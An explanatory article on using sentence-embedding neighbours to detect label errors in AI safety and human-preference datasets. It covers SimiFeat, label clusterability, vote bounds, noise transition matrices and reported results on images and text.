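# Using embedding geometry to find label errors in human preference and safety datasets

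## Labels, embeddings and the datasets in question

Embedding-based label checking is a family of methods for finding mistakes in the human judgments that developers use to train AI systems. A program turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get similar vectors. It then compares each text's label with the labels of the closest texts and flags the label if it does not fit. A flagged label is only possibly wrong, so someone still has to decide whether to remove it, reverse it or send it for human review.

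Researchers have tried using embedding geometry to find errors in safety labels and preference pairs. A safety label is a judgment that a single text or conversation is harmful or harmless. A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses to it, and the annotator's choice between them.

### A safety label and a preference pair

*BeaverTails*, a dataset that Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) built at Peking University, includes an entry in which a user asks how to hack Amazon to get free books. The assistant answers, "You cannot legally hack Amazon to get free books." The entry's label is "unsafe". *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) lists this entry among the errors its method detected and changes the label to "safe".

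Developers use labels like this one to train harm classifiers, models that read a text and output the probability that it is harmful. The classifiers screen what users send to an assistant and what the assistant sends back. Training raises the probability the classifier gives the recorded label, even if that label is wrong, so the Amazon entry makes it slightly more likely to block a harmless reply. The opposite mistake is more worrying, because a model that learns from unsafe conversations marked "safe" may itself become harmful.

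In one preference pair from the MultiPref dataset, the user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace is a better gift. One response gives a numbered list of factors and is 356 words long. The other is 53 words long and begins with the point that it depends on the person. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the pair as an example of annotators disagreeing about how long an answer should be. It is hard to say which choice would be a labeling mistake.

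Developers usually use preference pairs to train a reward model, which gives any response a score. They then adjust a language model by reinforcement learning so that its responses score highly. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, which the standard reward model follows, the probability that a person prefers response A to response B is 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d is A's score minus B's. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gives to the recorded choice.

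When the model already ranks a pair correctly, a reversed record changes its scores more than a correct record would, and the difference grows with the model's confidence. Suppose the model scores the better response 2 points higher, which gives that response a 0.88 probability of being preferred. A correct record pushes the two scores further apart in proportion to the remaining 0.12, while a reversed record pushes them together in proportion to 0.88, about seven times as strongly.

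Direct preference optimisation trains the language model without a separate reward model. It raises the model's probability of writing the chosen response relative to the rejected one, measured against a reference copy of the model, using a loss of the same logistic form as a reward model's. Reversed pairs therefore train the assistant directly. Where several people have judged a pair, developers commonly train on the majority vote, which discards the minority judgments before anyone looks for errors.

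### Embeddings and cosine similarity

A sentence embedding is the vector that a model computes for a whole text. Zhu and colleagues used a public model called all-mpnet-base-v2, which turns each text into 768 numbers. The individual numbers have no obvious meaning. What counts is the direction in which the vector points, and cosine similarity compares two directions:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

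The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product, found by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results, divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

In an invented example with three-entry vectors, the question about hacking Amazon is u = (3, 4, 0), a question about getting e-books without paying is v = (4, 3, 0), and the necklace question is w = (0, 3, 4). Each vector has length 5.

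- For u and v the products add up to 12 + 12 + 0 = 24, so the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96.
- For u and w they add up to 0 + 12 + 0 = 12, so the similarity is 12/25 = 0.48.

The e-book question is the nearest neighbour of the hacking question. Doubling every entry of v would not change the similarities, because the vector's length cancels out. Many programs use the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the similarity, here 0.04 and 0.52.

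Texts with similar meanings tend to have embeddings that are close together because of how developers train these models. Developers collect many pairs of related texts, such as a question and its answer or two wordings of one sentence. They then train the model to raise the similarity between embeddings within each pair and lower it between embeddings from different pairs. Since paired texts often share few words, the model does better at this when its embeddings reflect what the texts are about.

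Ordinary language models have some of this geometry too. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) averaged a 52-billion-parameter model's internal vectors over each of nearly 39,000 conversations and plotted the averages in two dimensions. Conversations with a common theme formed clusters, including one of 916 attempts to extract personal information.

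That map groups conversations by topic, but conversations on the same topic can differ in harm. For example, a reply that explains how to pick a lock shares most of its vocabulary with one that declines to explain it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined seven pairs of prompts with a cosine similarity of at least 0.70. They judged three pairs to be equivalent in meaning. In the other four, one prompt ought to count as more harmful than the other. Even with a good embedding, neighbour methods therefore need a text and its nearest neighbours to share the same true label, an assumption known as label clusterability.

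### Measuring how well a method finds errors

A label error is a recorded label that differs from the correct one under the labelling instructions, for instance because the annotator misread the text or made a careless mistake. Two people can also label an item differently for good reasons, so disagreement does not by itself show a label error. The noise rate is the share of items with label errors.

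Three numbers measure how well a detector finds label errors. Precision is the share of flagged labels that are wrong. Recall is the share of wrong labels that the detector flags. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and is high only when both are high.

Accuracy, the share of all items that the detector sorts correctly, looks like a simpler choice but misleads. Take 1,000 labels of which 200 are wrong, a noise rate of 20%:

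| Detector | Flags | Flags on wrong labels | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 0 | 0 | 80% | undefined | 0 | 0 |
| Flags 200 labels at random | 200 | 40 | 68% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Flags everything | 1,000 | 200 | 20% | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Flags 250 labels with some skill | 250 | 150 | 85% | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The detector that flags nothing is right about 800 of the 1,000 labels, but it is useless because it finds none of the 200 errors. Its accuracy is still only five points below the skilled detector's, while its F1 is 0. (Its precision is undefined, being zero divided by zero, but F1 can also be calculated by dividing twice the number of correct flags by the sum of twice the correct flags, the false alarms and the misses, which here gives 0/200.)

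F1 also depends on the noise rate. Flagging every item gives an F1 of 0.33 when 20% of labels are wrong but only about 0.10 when 5% are, so an F1 of 0.3 can be worthless on one dataset and respectable on another. F1 also doesn't account for how the flags are used. If a developer deletes every flagged item, precision matters most because each false alarm removes a correct label, whereas if a person reviews the flags, false alarms only take up the reviewer's time.

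Calculating any of these figures requires knowing which labels are wrong. Researchers often reverse some labels on purpose and check whether the method finds them. Alternatively, people can re-examine the flagged items, which measures precision but does not reveal the errors that the method missed.

The same measures are also used for classifiers that look for harmful text, and the two uses are easy to confuse. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI's moderation service on its own data and found an accuracy of 0.53, a recall of 0.05 and an F1 of 0.10, which means the service missed nearly all the unsafe exchanges. The F1 that Zhu and colleagues report on online comments also measures how well a classifier finds harmful text, not how well their detector finds bad labels. They chose F1 because harmless comments outnumber harmful ones by about ten to one.

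### The datasets

Repeated judgments are expensive. By Zhu and colleagues' reckoning, ten annotations for each of the roughly two million comments in Civil Comments, on seven separate labels and at 1.5 cents per judgment, cost about two million dollars. Many datasets therefore record a single judgment or a single final label per item:

- Anthropic's harmlessness data comes from crowdworkers who tried to provoke a chat assistant and, at each turn, picked the more harmful of two responses. The core set in Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, has 42,000 such comparisons, each judged by the worker who was holding the conversation. On a sample of the wider collection, which also covers helpfulness, Anthropic's own researchers agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time.
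- Anthropic's red-team data consists of the 38,961 conversations that Ganguli and colleagues mapped. The attackers scored their own success from 0 to 4, so the number is a self-assessment and not a harm rating. Three reviewers re-scored 1,000 of the conversations. Agreement among the four raters, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.32.
- PKU-SafeRLHF has safety labels on 265,000 question-and-answer pairs, which people and an AI system produced jointly, and 166,800 preference comparisons. Zhu and colleagues worked on an earlier SafeRLHF release.
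- PRISM, from Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, follows 1,500 people from 75 countries through 8,011 conversations with language models. They wrote their own prompts and rated the responses from 1 to 100. Each item has one rater, but each rater has about 45 items, all under one pseudonymous identifier.

Other collections have several annotators per item:

- Civil Comments holds nearly two million reader comments from a defunct commenting platform. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, define a toxic comment as one rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone want to leave the discussion. Up to ten annotators saw each comment, and some comments had more, according to *Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification*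 (2023). The label is the fraction who called it toxic.
- BeaverTails exists in two sizes. The release of 30,000 question-and-answer pairs has one crowdworker per pair; the larger one has 3.34 on average. In the larger release annotators agreed on 82% of safety labels but only 61% of comparisons of harmlessness.
- HelpSteer2 has helpfulness scores from three to five people on each of two responses per prompt. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) kept the three scores closest to one another and then dropped about 10% of the samples because the annotators still differed too much.
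- MultiPref has 10,461 preference pairs with four annotations each, two from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from ordinary crowdworkers, as *ResponseRank* (2025) describes it.
- PluriHarms is the smallest and the deepest. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had the same 100 people rate all 150 prompts for harm from 0 to 100. The prompts come from a language model, and the selection favours borderline cases.

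The number of people who judged an item determines what a researcher can learn about a suspicious label. If four people compared the necklace answers and one chose differently, the researcher can see the split and ask about it. If only that one person compared them, the record looks the same whether the choice was a slip or a minority judgment, meaning a considered view that most annotators would not share. A neighbour method can then use only the labels on other texts, and other people may have assigned most of those labels.

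The larger BeaverTails release has 333,963 entries but only 99,734 distinct question-and-answer pairs. Unless someone removes the duplicates, a text's nearest neighbours can be copies of itself with other annotators' labels.

Even when several people annotate an item, the label given to a detector may not be the majority view. Zhu and colleagues counted a comment in Civil Comments as toxic if at least 30% of its annotators had said so. For the red-team data, they treated scores of 2 and above as harmful, whereas Ganguli and colleagues had counted an attack as successful only at 3 or above. Wang and colleagues removed much of the annotator disagreement from HelpSteer2 before publishing it, though they acknowledged that some of it could stem from subjectivity or personal preference. Zhang and colleagues later released the individual annotations, including those on the discarded samples.

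The datasets also differ in the instructions they gave annotators. BeaverTails annotators checked each exchange against 14 categories of harm, so a label can clearly be wrong. Anthropic largely let its workers decide what "harmful" meant, and PRISM set no guidelines for a good response. In the Anthropic and PRISM data, a person can still click the wrong button, but it is much harder to show that a deliberate answer is an error.

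Zhu and colleagues' method marked an average of 6.16% of labels as wrong across 11 datasets that they made from Civil Comments, BeaverTails, SafeRLHF and the two Anthropic collections. Before developers act on flags like these, they still need to know whether such methods find real errors in this kind of data and whose judgments the methods remove.

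## Judging a label by the labels of its nearest neighbours

The simplest neighbour method flags a text's label when most of the nearest texts have a different label. How well this works depends on how often nearby texts share the same true label, a property called label clusterability.

### What label clusterability means

*Detecting Corrupted Labels Without Training a Model to Predict* (Zhu, Dong and Liu, 2022) defines (k, δ) label clusterability. A dataset satisfies it if an item and its k nearest neighbours all have the same true label with probability at least 1 − δ. With k = 10 and δ = 0.3, for example, an item and its ten nearest neighbours all have the same true label at least 70% of the time.

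The definition is about true labels, which nobody can observe directly. Recorded labels in such a group may still differ because some are errors, and a neighbour method looks for these differences.

*Clusterability as an Alternative to Anchor Points When Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) used a strict version of the assumption, with δ = 0, and applied it to only two neighbours per item because the condition gets harder to meet as k grows. Items with the same label can still form several separate clusters. Harmful texts about fraud can be far from harmful texts about weapons, as long as each text's closest neighbours are also harmful.

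Clusterability can fail because the text doesn't contain enough information to determine the label. Someone who asks how to open a locked car may have lost the keys or may be a thief, and careful annotators following the same instructions could reasonably disagree. A better embedding can't fix this. Clusterability can also fail because the embedding is poor for the task and puts texts with different true labels close together, as with the replies that explain and decline to explain how to pick a lock. Both problems produce neighbourhoods with mixed labels, so a detector can't distinguish them from those labels alone.

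### From editing data to finding errors

Researchers were comparing examples' labels with those of their neighbours long before text embeddings existed. Wilson (1972), in *Asymptotic Properties of Nearest Neighbor Rules Using Edited Data*, aimed to improve the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new item the class of the closest stored example. Wilson's rule deletes a stored example if its class differs from the most common class among its K nearest neighbours. In one of Wilson's problems, where the two classes follow bell curves centred at −2 and +2, applying this rule with K = 3 gives the classifier an error rate only about 10% above the lowest any classifier could achieve, provided there are very many examples.

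Wilson treated all the stored classes as correct. An example from the +2 class that lands at −1 has the right label, but the rule will usually delete it because most examples around −1 belong to the other class. The deletion still helps the classifier, which no longer copies an atypical example. So an improvement in a model after this kind of cleaning doesn't prove that the deleted labels were wrong.

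Bahri, Jiang and Gupta (2020), in *Deep k-NN for Noisy Labels*, used the rule on labels they had deliberately corrupted. They trained a neural network on the noisy data and took each example's vector from the final (logit) layer, which has one number per class. They then removed the examples whose labels disagreed with their neighbours and trained a new network on the rest. This method mostly matched or beat the alternatives they tried, but it did worse on some image datasets when the errors followed a fixed pattern, such as always confusing one class with a particular other class.

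They also proved that, with enough data and away from borderline cases, the neighbours disagree with a label exactly when it is not the most probable label for that item. A flagged label is therefore not always a mistake. If careful annotators call a certain kind of message harmful 70% of the time, the rule flags the "harmless" labels that make up the other 30%.

The proof also needs the wrong labels to be spread out. In a simulation with 100 correct and 100 wrong labels, the neighbour vote became less accurate as the wrong ones moved closer together.

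A network trained on wrong labels may memorise them and place a mislabelled item among items of the class it was wrongly given. Zhu, Dong and Liu avoided this by taking vectors from a model that had never seen the dataset's labels. Their detector, SimiFeat, needs no further training. *SEI-SHIELD* (2026) applies the same idea to radio signals, scoring each signal by the share of its neighbours that have the same label.

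### How SimiFeat works

SimiFeat goes through these steps:

1. It computes an embedding for every item.
2. For each item, it finds the k nearest neighbours by cosine similarity.
3. It counts how often each label occurs among the item and its neighbours and turns the counts into shares. The list of shares is the item's soft label.
4. It decides from the soft label whether to flag the item, either by voting or by ranking.
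5. It repeats all this 21 times on randomly altered copies of the data and keeps the flags that come up in more than half of the runs.

The BeaverTails entry about hacking Amazon has the recorded label "unsafe". If eight of its ten nearest neighbours are labelled "safe" and two "unsafe", then counting the entry's own label gives eight "safe" and three "unsafe", so the soft label is (0.73, 0.27).

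The voting version picks the label with the largest share, breaking ties at random, and flags the item if its recorded label differs. Here it picks "safe" and flags the entry.

The ranking version scores each item and flags those with the lowest scores. The score is the cosine similarity between the soft label and a vector with a 1 for the recorded label and 0 everywhere else. This equals the recorded label's share divided by the length of the soft label vector, which for the Amazon entry is 0.27/0.78, or about 0.35. SimiFeat ranks the items separately for each recorded label. It decides how many to flag by using the neighbours' labels to estimate how many labels of each kind are wrong.

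Zhu, Dong and Liu use three items to explain why they don't simply rank by the share. There are three possible labels, and the true label of every item is 1:

| Item | Soft label | Recorded label | Share of recorded label | Cosine score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.60, 0.40, 0.00) | 1 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| B | (0.60, 0.40, 0.00) | 2 (wrong) | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| C | (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) | 1 | 0.34 | 0.59 |

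Only B has a wrong label, but C has the lowest share and would look the most suspicious. C's share is low because its neighbourhood is very mixed, and no other label has more support there. A mixed soft label is also a shorter vector: C's has length 0.58, while A's and B's have length 0.72. Dividing by the length therefore raises C's score more and puts B at the bottom, where it belongs. (The example only illustrates the score. Since B has a different recorded label, the full procedure would rank it in a separate list.)

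With only two possible labels, this correction doesn't change the order. If the recorded label's share is p, the cosine score is p / √(p² + (1 − p)²), which always rises with p. For "harmful" and "harmless" labels, the ranking and voting versions therefore differ only in their cutoffs. Voting flags an item when its recorded label has less than half the support, while ranking flags as many items as it estimates to be wrong, even if voting would not flag some of them.

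### How often the vote is right

Zhu, Dong and Liu also worked out a lower bound on the probability that the vote picks an item's true label. They assume two possible labels, and that each recorded label is wrong with probability at most e, independently of the others.

Suppose first that the item and its k neighbours all have the same true label. The k + 1 recorded labels are then like k + 1 separate attempts to record that one label. The vote succeeds if fewer than half of them are wrong. If each is wrong with probability e, the probability that exactly j of them are wrong is

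C(k+1, j) × e^j × (1 − e)^(k+1−j),

where C(k+1, j) is the number of ways to choose j labels out of k + 1. Adding this up over every j below (k + 1)/2 gives the probability that the vote succeeds, which we can call B. Since the items all share a true label with probability at least 1 − δ,

P(vote is right) ≥ (1 − δ) × B.

For k = 10 and 20% noise, there are eleven labels, and the vote is right if at most five are wrong. The probabilities of zero to five wrong labels are 0.086, 0.236, 0.295, 0.221, 0.111 and 0.039, which add up to a B of about 0.988. If δ is 0.3, the vote is right at least 69% of the time.

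The vote's reliability depends heavily on the assumption that labelling errors are independent. If one annotator misunderstood the instructions and labelled all eleven texts, the labels could easily all be wrong, and the vote would confirm the mistake. The same could happen if several annotators shared the same misreading of a slang term. The noise rate also has to be below one half locally, not just on average. In a part of the dataset where 60% of labels are wrong, the vote tends to flag the correct ones, and adding neighbours makes this worse.

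Even a vote among neighbours that is usually right can produce many false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 labels are wrong, and the vote correctly identifies 96% of the wrong labels and 96% of the correct ones. It finds 48 of the 50 errors but also flags 38 correct labels, so its precision is only 0.56.

### Choosing k

A larger k makes the vote more reliable if all the items share a true label, because a few errors matter less among many labels. But it also makes it less likely that they do share one, because the extra neighbours are further away. The table gives B for several values of k:

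| k | B at 20% noise | B at 40% noise |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.896 | 0.648 |
| 4 | 0.942 | 0.683 |
| 10 | 0.988 | 0.753 |
| 20 | 0.999 | 0.826 |

At 20% noise, raising k above 10 gains little. Suppose 60% of items share a true label with all ten of their nearest neighbours. Raising k to 20 then improves the bound only if at least 59.4% of items share a true label with all twenty. At 40% noise, the threshold is only 54.8%, so a larger k is more useful when the labels are very noisy.

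Zhu, Dong and Liu make a similar comparison between k = 5 and k = 20 at 40% noise. If δ is 0.2 for five neighbours, twenty neighbours give a better bound only if their δ is below 0.47. This comparison overstates the advantage of twenty neighbours, because an example and its five neighbours have six labels, which can split three to three, and the bound counts every tie as a failure. As a result, B is only 0.54 for k = 5, lower than the 0.68 for k = 4.

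When they calculated the bound for image embeddings of different quality, it mostly rose with k at first and then fell. They used k = 10 in all their experiments. Bahri and colleagues used k = 500 on their larger datasets and found that the exact value hardly mattered. The difference probably comes from how the vectors were produced. A network trained to separate the classes places examples of the same class close together, so hundreds of neighbours can share a true label. A general-purpose embedding is not trained to do this.

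The best k also depends on how many similar items there are. If a dataset has only five harmful texts of some rare kind and everything else near them is harmless, each will have at least six harmless neighbours when k = 10. The vote will flag all five, even though their labels are correct.

### Results on images

The main tests of SimiFeat date from 2022 and used photographs. CIFAR-10 contains small images in ten classes, such as cats and trucks, and CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes. Both have trusted labels, and researchers had also collected 50,000 labels for each from crowdworkers. About 16% of the crowdworkers' labels were wrong for CIFAR-10 and about 40% for CIFAR-100. Researchers could therefore test SimiFeat on real human errors and check every flag against the trusted labels.

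On the CIFAR-10 errors, SimiFeat's ranking version had an F1 of 0.83 and its voting version 0.82. Confident learning, which trains a classifier on the noisy labels and flags those to which it gives a low probability, had 0.56. Deep k-NN filtering also had 0.56, though Zhu, Dong and Liu had to write their own version because the original code wasn't public. On CIFAR-100, the ranking version had 0.75 and confident learning 0.65.

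Much of this advantage came from the embedding. In a second experiment, every method used the same vectors from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on images and their captions. On CIFAR-10, SimiFeat's F1 rose to 0.87, but confident learning's also rose, to 0.70, and deep k-NN's to 0.83. On CIFAR-100, SimiFeat tied at 0.79 with TracIn, which measures how strongly each example influences the training of a classifier.

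Zhu, Dong and Liu also ran the ranking version with different embedding models and measured how often an item and its ten neighbours all had the same true label:

| Embedding model | CIFAR-10: all share a true label | CIFAR-10: F1 | CIFAR-100: all share a true label | CIFAR-100: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, trained on other photographs | 36% | 0.75 | 11% | 0.75 |
| ResNet-34, trained on other photographs | 48% | 0.80 | 16% | 0.77 |
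| CLIP | 64% | 0.87 | 20% | 0.79 |
| ResNet-34, trained on CIFAR-10 images without labels | 69% | 0.83 | 3% | 0.68 |
| ResNet-34, trained on CIFAR-100 images without labels | 19% | 0.60 | 22% | 0.75 |
| ResNet-34, trained on CIFAR-10 with correct labels | 99% | 0.98 | 0.2% | 0.61 |

The last model is nearly perfect on CIFAR-10, but nobody could use it in practice because training it requires the correct labels. An embedding that works very well for one set of labels can also be almost useless for another. On CIFAR-100, the same model's F1 is 0.61, barely above the 0.57 a detector would get by flagging everything.

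F1 is often high even though most items fail the strict condition, because a single neighbour with a different true label violates the condition but rarely changes the result of a vote. With CLIP on CIFAR-100, only a fifth of items share a true label with all ten neighbours, and F1 is still 0.79.

Suppose there are two possible labels, 20% of the recorded labels are wrong, and each neighbour independently has a 90% chance of sharing the item's true label. The chance that all ten neighbours share it is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the bound guarantees a correct vote only 34% of the time. But each neighbour's recorded label matches the item's true label with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, and the vote is right about 96% of the time. With a hundred classes the vote can do even better, because the labels that don't match may be spread over many classes, and the true class can then win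 with less than half of the votes.

Real strays aren't independent, however. They tend to gather along the borders between classes, where a vote can easily go the wrong way.

### Tests on text

Judging a label by the labels of its nearest neighbours is harder for text than for photographs, according to *Beyond Images* (Zhu, Wang and Liu, 2022). Text embeddings also encode features unrelated to the label, such as common words like "the" and "is", and cosine similarity weights every part of the vector equally.

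They illustrate this by comparing an item at (0.8, 1, 0.7) with a class 1 item at (1, 0, 1) and a class 2 item at (0, 1, 0). The first item is closer to the class 1 item, with a similarity of 0.73 against 0.69. But if the third entry is mostly irrelevant and gets a weight of 0.1, the similarities become 0.64 and 0.77, and the class 2 item becomes the nearest neighbour.

Their remedy is to separate the embedding into uncorrelated parts and give more weight to those that best predict the recorded labels. On DBpedia, a dataset of encyclopedia entries in 14 classes, this led to about two thirds less error in their estimates of how often each label is wrong at the lowest noise level.

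Dang, Nguyen and Inoue (2025), in *Detecting and Rectifying Noisy Labels*, tested a newer neighbour method on two text datasets. Snippets contains web search results on eight topics, and IMDB contains positive and negative film reviews. They deliberately changed some labels, then scored each text by how many of its most similar texts in a separate set of 1,000 had the same label. They suspected the texts with the lowest scores of being mislabelled.

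They took the vectors either from BERT, a small language model that they had trained further on the noisy labels, or from general-purpose Llama models that they had not. These are the percentages for detection accuracy with 10% of labels changed at random:

| Source of the vectors | Snippets (topic) | IMDB (positive or negative) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on the task | 89.2 | 73.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.9 | 29.5 |
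| Llama-3.2-1B | 57.2 | 21.1 |

The general-purpose models did much worse, especially on the film reviews. Dang and colleagues argue that the method works better with more classes and that models not trained on the task don't keep the classes apart. Another likely reason is that a general-purpose model places reviews of similar films close together whether or not the reviewer liked them. Safety labels may have the same problem, because harmful and harmless texts are often about the same topic.

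A model trained on the task can learn the label errors too. Dang and colleagues changed the labels of 5% of the Snippets texts. BERT's detection accuracy was 85.3% when the changed texts were chosen at random, but 47.6% when they were close together. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell less, from 51.2% to 41.7%. BERT had probably learned the clustered errors as if they were a real pattern.

An earlier comparison looks worse for neighbour methods than it is. *Annotation Error Detection* (2022), a benchmark of methods for finding errors in language datasets, included a score based on the nearest neighbours of each text. It reports an average precision of 0.13, 0.05 and 0.11 for this score on three text classification datasets. (Average precision summarises how near the top of a ranking the errors are, with 1 being perfect.) Using the probability that a trained classifier gave to each recorded label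 reached 0.87, 0.28 and 0.27.

The benchmark attributes the poor results to the difficulty of measuring distances between vectors with many entries and to the quality of the embeddings. But the score measures only how mixed the neighbours' labels are and ignores the text's own label. If a text is labelled "harmful" and its ten nearest neighbours are all labelled "harmless", the neighbourhood isn't mixed, so the score rates the text as least suspicious even though this is the most obvious kind of error. The poor results are therefore little evidence of how well the neighbour vote works.

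Neighbours can also help to check flags from another method. Desmond, Finegan-Dollak and colleagues (2020), in *Label Noise in Context*, first flagged labels when several classifiers agreed on a different one, then dropped the flag if the recorded label was the most common among the text's neighbours. Across five datasets of short texts with random errors, this raised average precision from 0.73 to 0.75 with a general sentence embedding and to 0.82 with vectors from a network trained on the data. (Here average precision just means the precision averaged over datasets and noise levels.)

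Desmond and colleagues also tested more plausible errors. To imitate a confused annotator, they replaced some labels with the wrong label that a classifier considered most likely. In that test, filtering with the trained network's vectors lowered F1 from 0.67 to 0.59 because it removed too many correct flags.

The person reviewing the flagged labels also saw the neighbours. "Unexpected increase in running ability" had the label "sports", which doesn't look wrong by itself. But similar questions about stamina and running goals had the label "fitness", so the reviewer could see why the method had flagged it and decide how to distinguish the two labels.

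Some recent work applies the idea to data for training AI assistants. *Improving Data Efficiency via Curating LLM-Driven Rating Systems* (2024) looks for mistakes in the quality ratings a language model gave to instruction-answer pairs. *Reclaiming Low-Quality Instruction Data with Rule-Guided LLM Reconstruction* (2025) follows the same approach, using agreement between neighbours to suggest corrected ratings.

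One example from the 2024 paper looks like a real inconsistency. A correct calculation of 15% of 100 got a rating of 1, while its two nearest neighbours, correct calculations of 50% of 300 and 15% of 500, both got 3. In another example, the answer "Rusty Red" got a rating of 2. Its two neighbours were a question about the colour of Mars, rated 5, and a request to write a multiple-choice question whose answer is Mars, rated 1. The subjects are similar but the tasks differ, so there is little reason to expect the answers to be equally good.

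## Estimating how many labels are wrong without knowing the right ones

SimiFeat's ranking version estimates the number of wrong labels without knowing any of the true ones, using how often neighbouring labels agree. It then flags that many labels.

### The noise transition matrix

A noise transition matrix is a table that gives, for each true label, the probability of each recorded label. Suppose annotators mark 20% of harmful texts as harmless and 10% of harmless texts as harmful:

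| True label | Recorded as "harmful" | Recorded as "harmless" |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Harmless | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The noise rate also depends on how common harmful texts are. If 30% of the texts in the dataset are harmful, and 20% of those and 10% of the rest are mislabeled, then 13% of all labels are wrong (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.13).

Many methods estimate the matrix from anchor points, which are items that almost certainly have a particular true label. If annotators marked 80 out of 100 clearly harmful texts as harmful, the first entry would be about 0.8. But there may be few anchor points, and finding them usually means training a model on the noisy labels. *Clusterability as an Alternative to Anchor Points When Learning with Noisy Labels* introduced an estimator that doesn't need anchor points.

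If three annotators label each text independently, the pattern of their agreements shows how often they make mistakes, even if nobody knows the right answers. Most datasets have only one label per text, so the estimator also uses the labels of the text's two nearest neighbours, which Zhu, Wang and Liu describe as a proxy for two extra labels on the same item.

### Working back from agreement to error rates

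Let p be the share of texts that are harmful, a the probability that annotators mark a harmful text as harmful, and b the probability that they mark a harmless one as harmful. In the example, p = 0.3, a = 0.8 and b = 0.1. If a text and its two neighbours have the same true label and the errors are independent, the probabilities that one, two and three of their labels all say "harmful" are:

- c₁ = pa + (1 − p)b = 0.24 + 0.07 = 0.31
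- c₂ = pa² + (1 − p)b² = 0.192 + 0.007 = 0.199
- c₃ = pa³ + (1 − p)b³ = 0.1536 + 0.0007 = 0.1543

A developer can measure c₁, c₂ and c₃ by counting labels, without knowing p, a or b. The unknowns then follow from some algebra:

1. The numbers a and b are the roots of t² − st + m = 0, where s is their sum and m their product. So a² = sa − m and b² = sb − m.
2. Multiplying these equations by p and 1 − p and adding them gives c₂ = sc₁ − m. Multiplying them by a and b first gives c₃ = sc₂ − mc₁.
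3. With the measured values, 0.199 = 0.31s − m and 0.1543 = 0.199s − 0.31m. The solution is s = 0.9 and m = 0.08.
4. The equation is therefore t² − 0.9t + 0.08 = 0, or (t − 0.8)(t − 0.1) = 0, and its roots are 0.8 and 0.1.
5. The share of harmful texts is p = (c₁ − b)/(a − b) = 0.21/0.7 = 0.3.

The algebra doesn't determine which root belongs to the harmful texts. The counts would be the same if 70% of texts were harmful and annotators marked 10% of the harmful texts and 80% of the harmless ones as harmful. The estimator rules this out with the assumption that labels are right more often than wrong.

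Two labels would not be enough, because different error rates can produce the same c₁ and c₂. Suppose 48.3% of texts were harmful, and annotators marked 64.2% of those as harmful but never marked a harmless text as harmful. Then c₁ and c₂ would still be 0.31 and 0.199, but 17% of labels would be wrong instead of 13%. Only c₃ would change, from 0.154 to 0.128. *InstanT* (2023), a paper on learning from partly labelled data, presents a proof by Liu and colleagues that two noisy labels can't identify the matrix in general, but three can.

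The full estimator handles any number of classes. It repeatedly samples items, counts every combination of labels among each item and its two neighbours, and searches for the matrix and class shares that best reproduce the counts. Zhu, Song and Liu, who invented the estimator, proved that if their assumptions hold and the frequencies are measured perfectly, only the true matrix fits. For a simple kind of matrix, they also showed that the error with real counts shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so halving it takes about four times as much data.

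### From error rates to a number of flags

The matrix gives the chance that a harmful text has the wrong label. To decide how many "harmful" labels to flag, Zhu, Dong and Liu need the chance that a text with that label is really harmless. Bayes' rule converts one into the other:

P(truly harmful, given the label "harmful") = (0.8 × 0.3) / 0.31 = 0.774

The remaining 22.6% of "harmful" labels should be wrong. For "harmless" labels, the same calculation gives (0.9 × 0.7) / 0.69 = 0.913, so 8.7% should be wrong. In a dataset of 10,000 texts, the method would flag these numbers of labels:

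| Recorded label | Texts | Lowest-scoring labels to flag |
|---|---|---|
| "Harmful" | 3,100 | 700 |
| "Harmless" | 6,900 | 600 |

A "harmful" label is much more likely to be wrong than a "harmless" one, even though annotators make mistakes on harmless texts half as often as on harmful ones. Harmless texts are more common, so mislabeling a small fraction of them produces many false "harmful" labels.

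A method can estimate the number of wrong labels perfectly and still flag some correct ones. If 700 "harmful" labels are wrong and the method flags 700, but 200 of those flagged are correct, it has missed 200 wrong ones. Precision and recall are then both 500/700, or 0.71. Overestimating the number lowers precision, and underestimating it lowers recall.

### What the estimate assumes

The calculation depends on four assumptions:

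- A text and its two nearest neighbours have the same true label.
- Once the true label is fixed, an error on one text doesn't make an error on its neighbours more likely.
- The error rates are the same throughout the region of the dataset that the matrix describes.
- Labels are right more often than wrong.

With two possible labels, there are essentially three measured frequencies and three unknowns, so the equations can have a plausible solution even when the assumptions are false. A good fit is therefore little evidence that the assumptions are true.

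The first assumption often fails even though it involves only two neighbours. Zhu, Song and Liu checked it on CIFAR-10 with vectors from networks trained on partly wrong labels. When 20% of the labels were wrong, 89% of images shared a true class with both neighbours, and when 40% were wrong, 80% did. Copies of a text labelled by different people, as in BeaverTails, are the ideal case because they certainly have the same true label.

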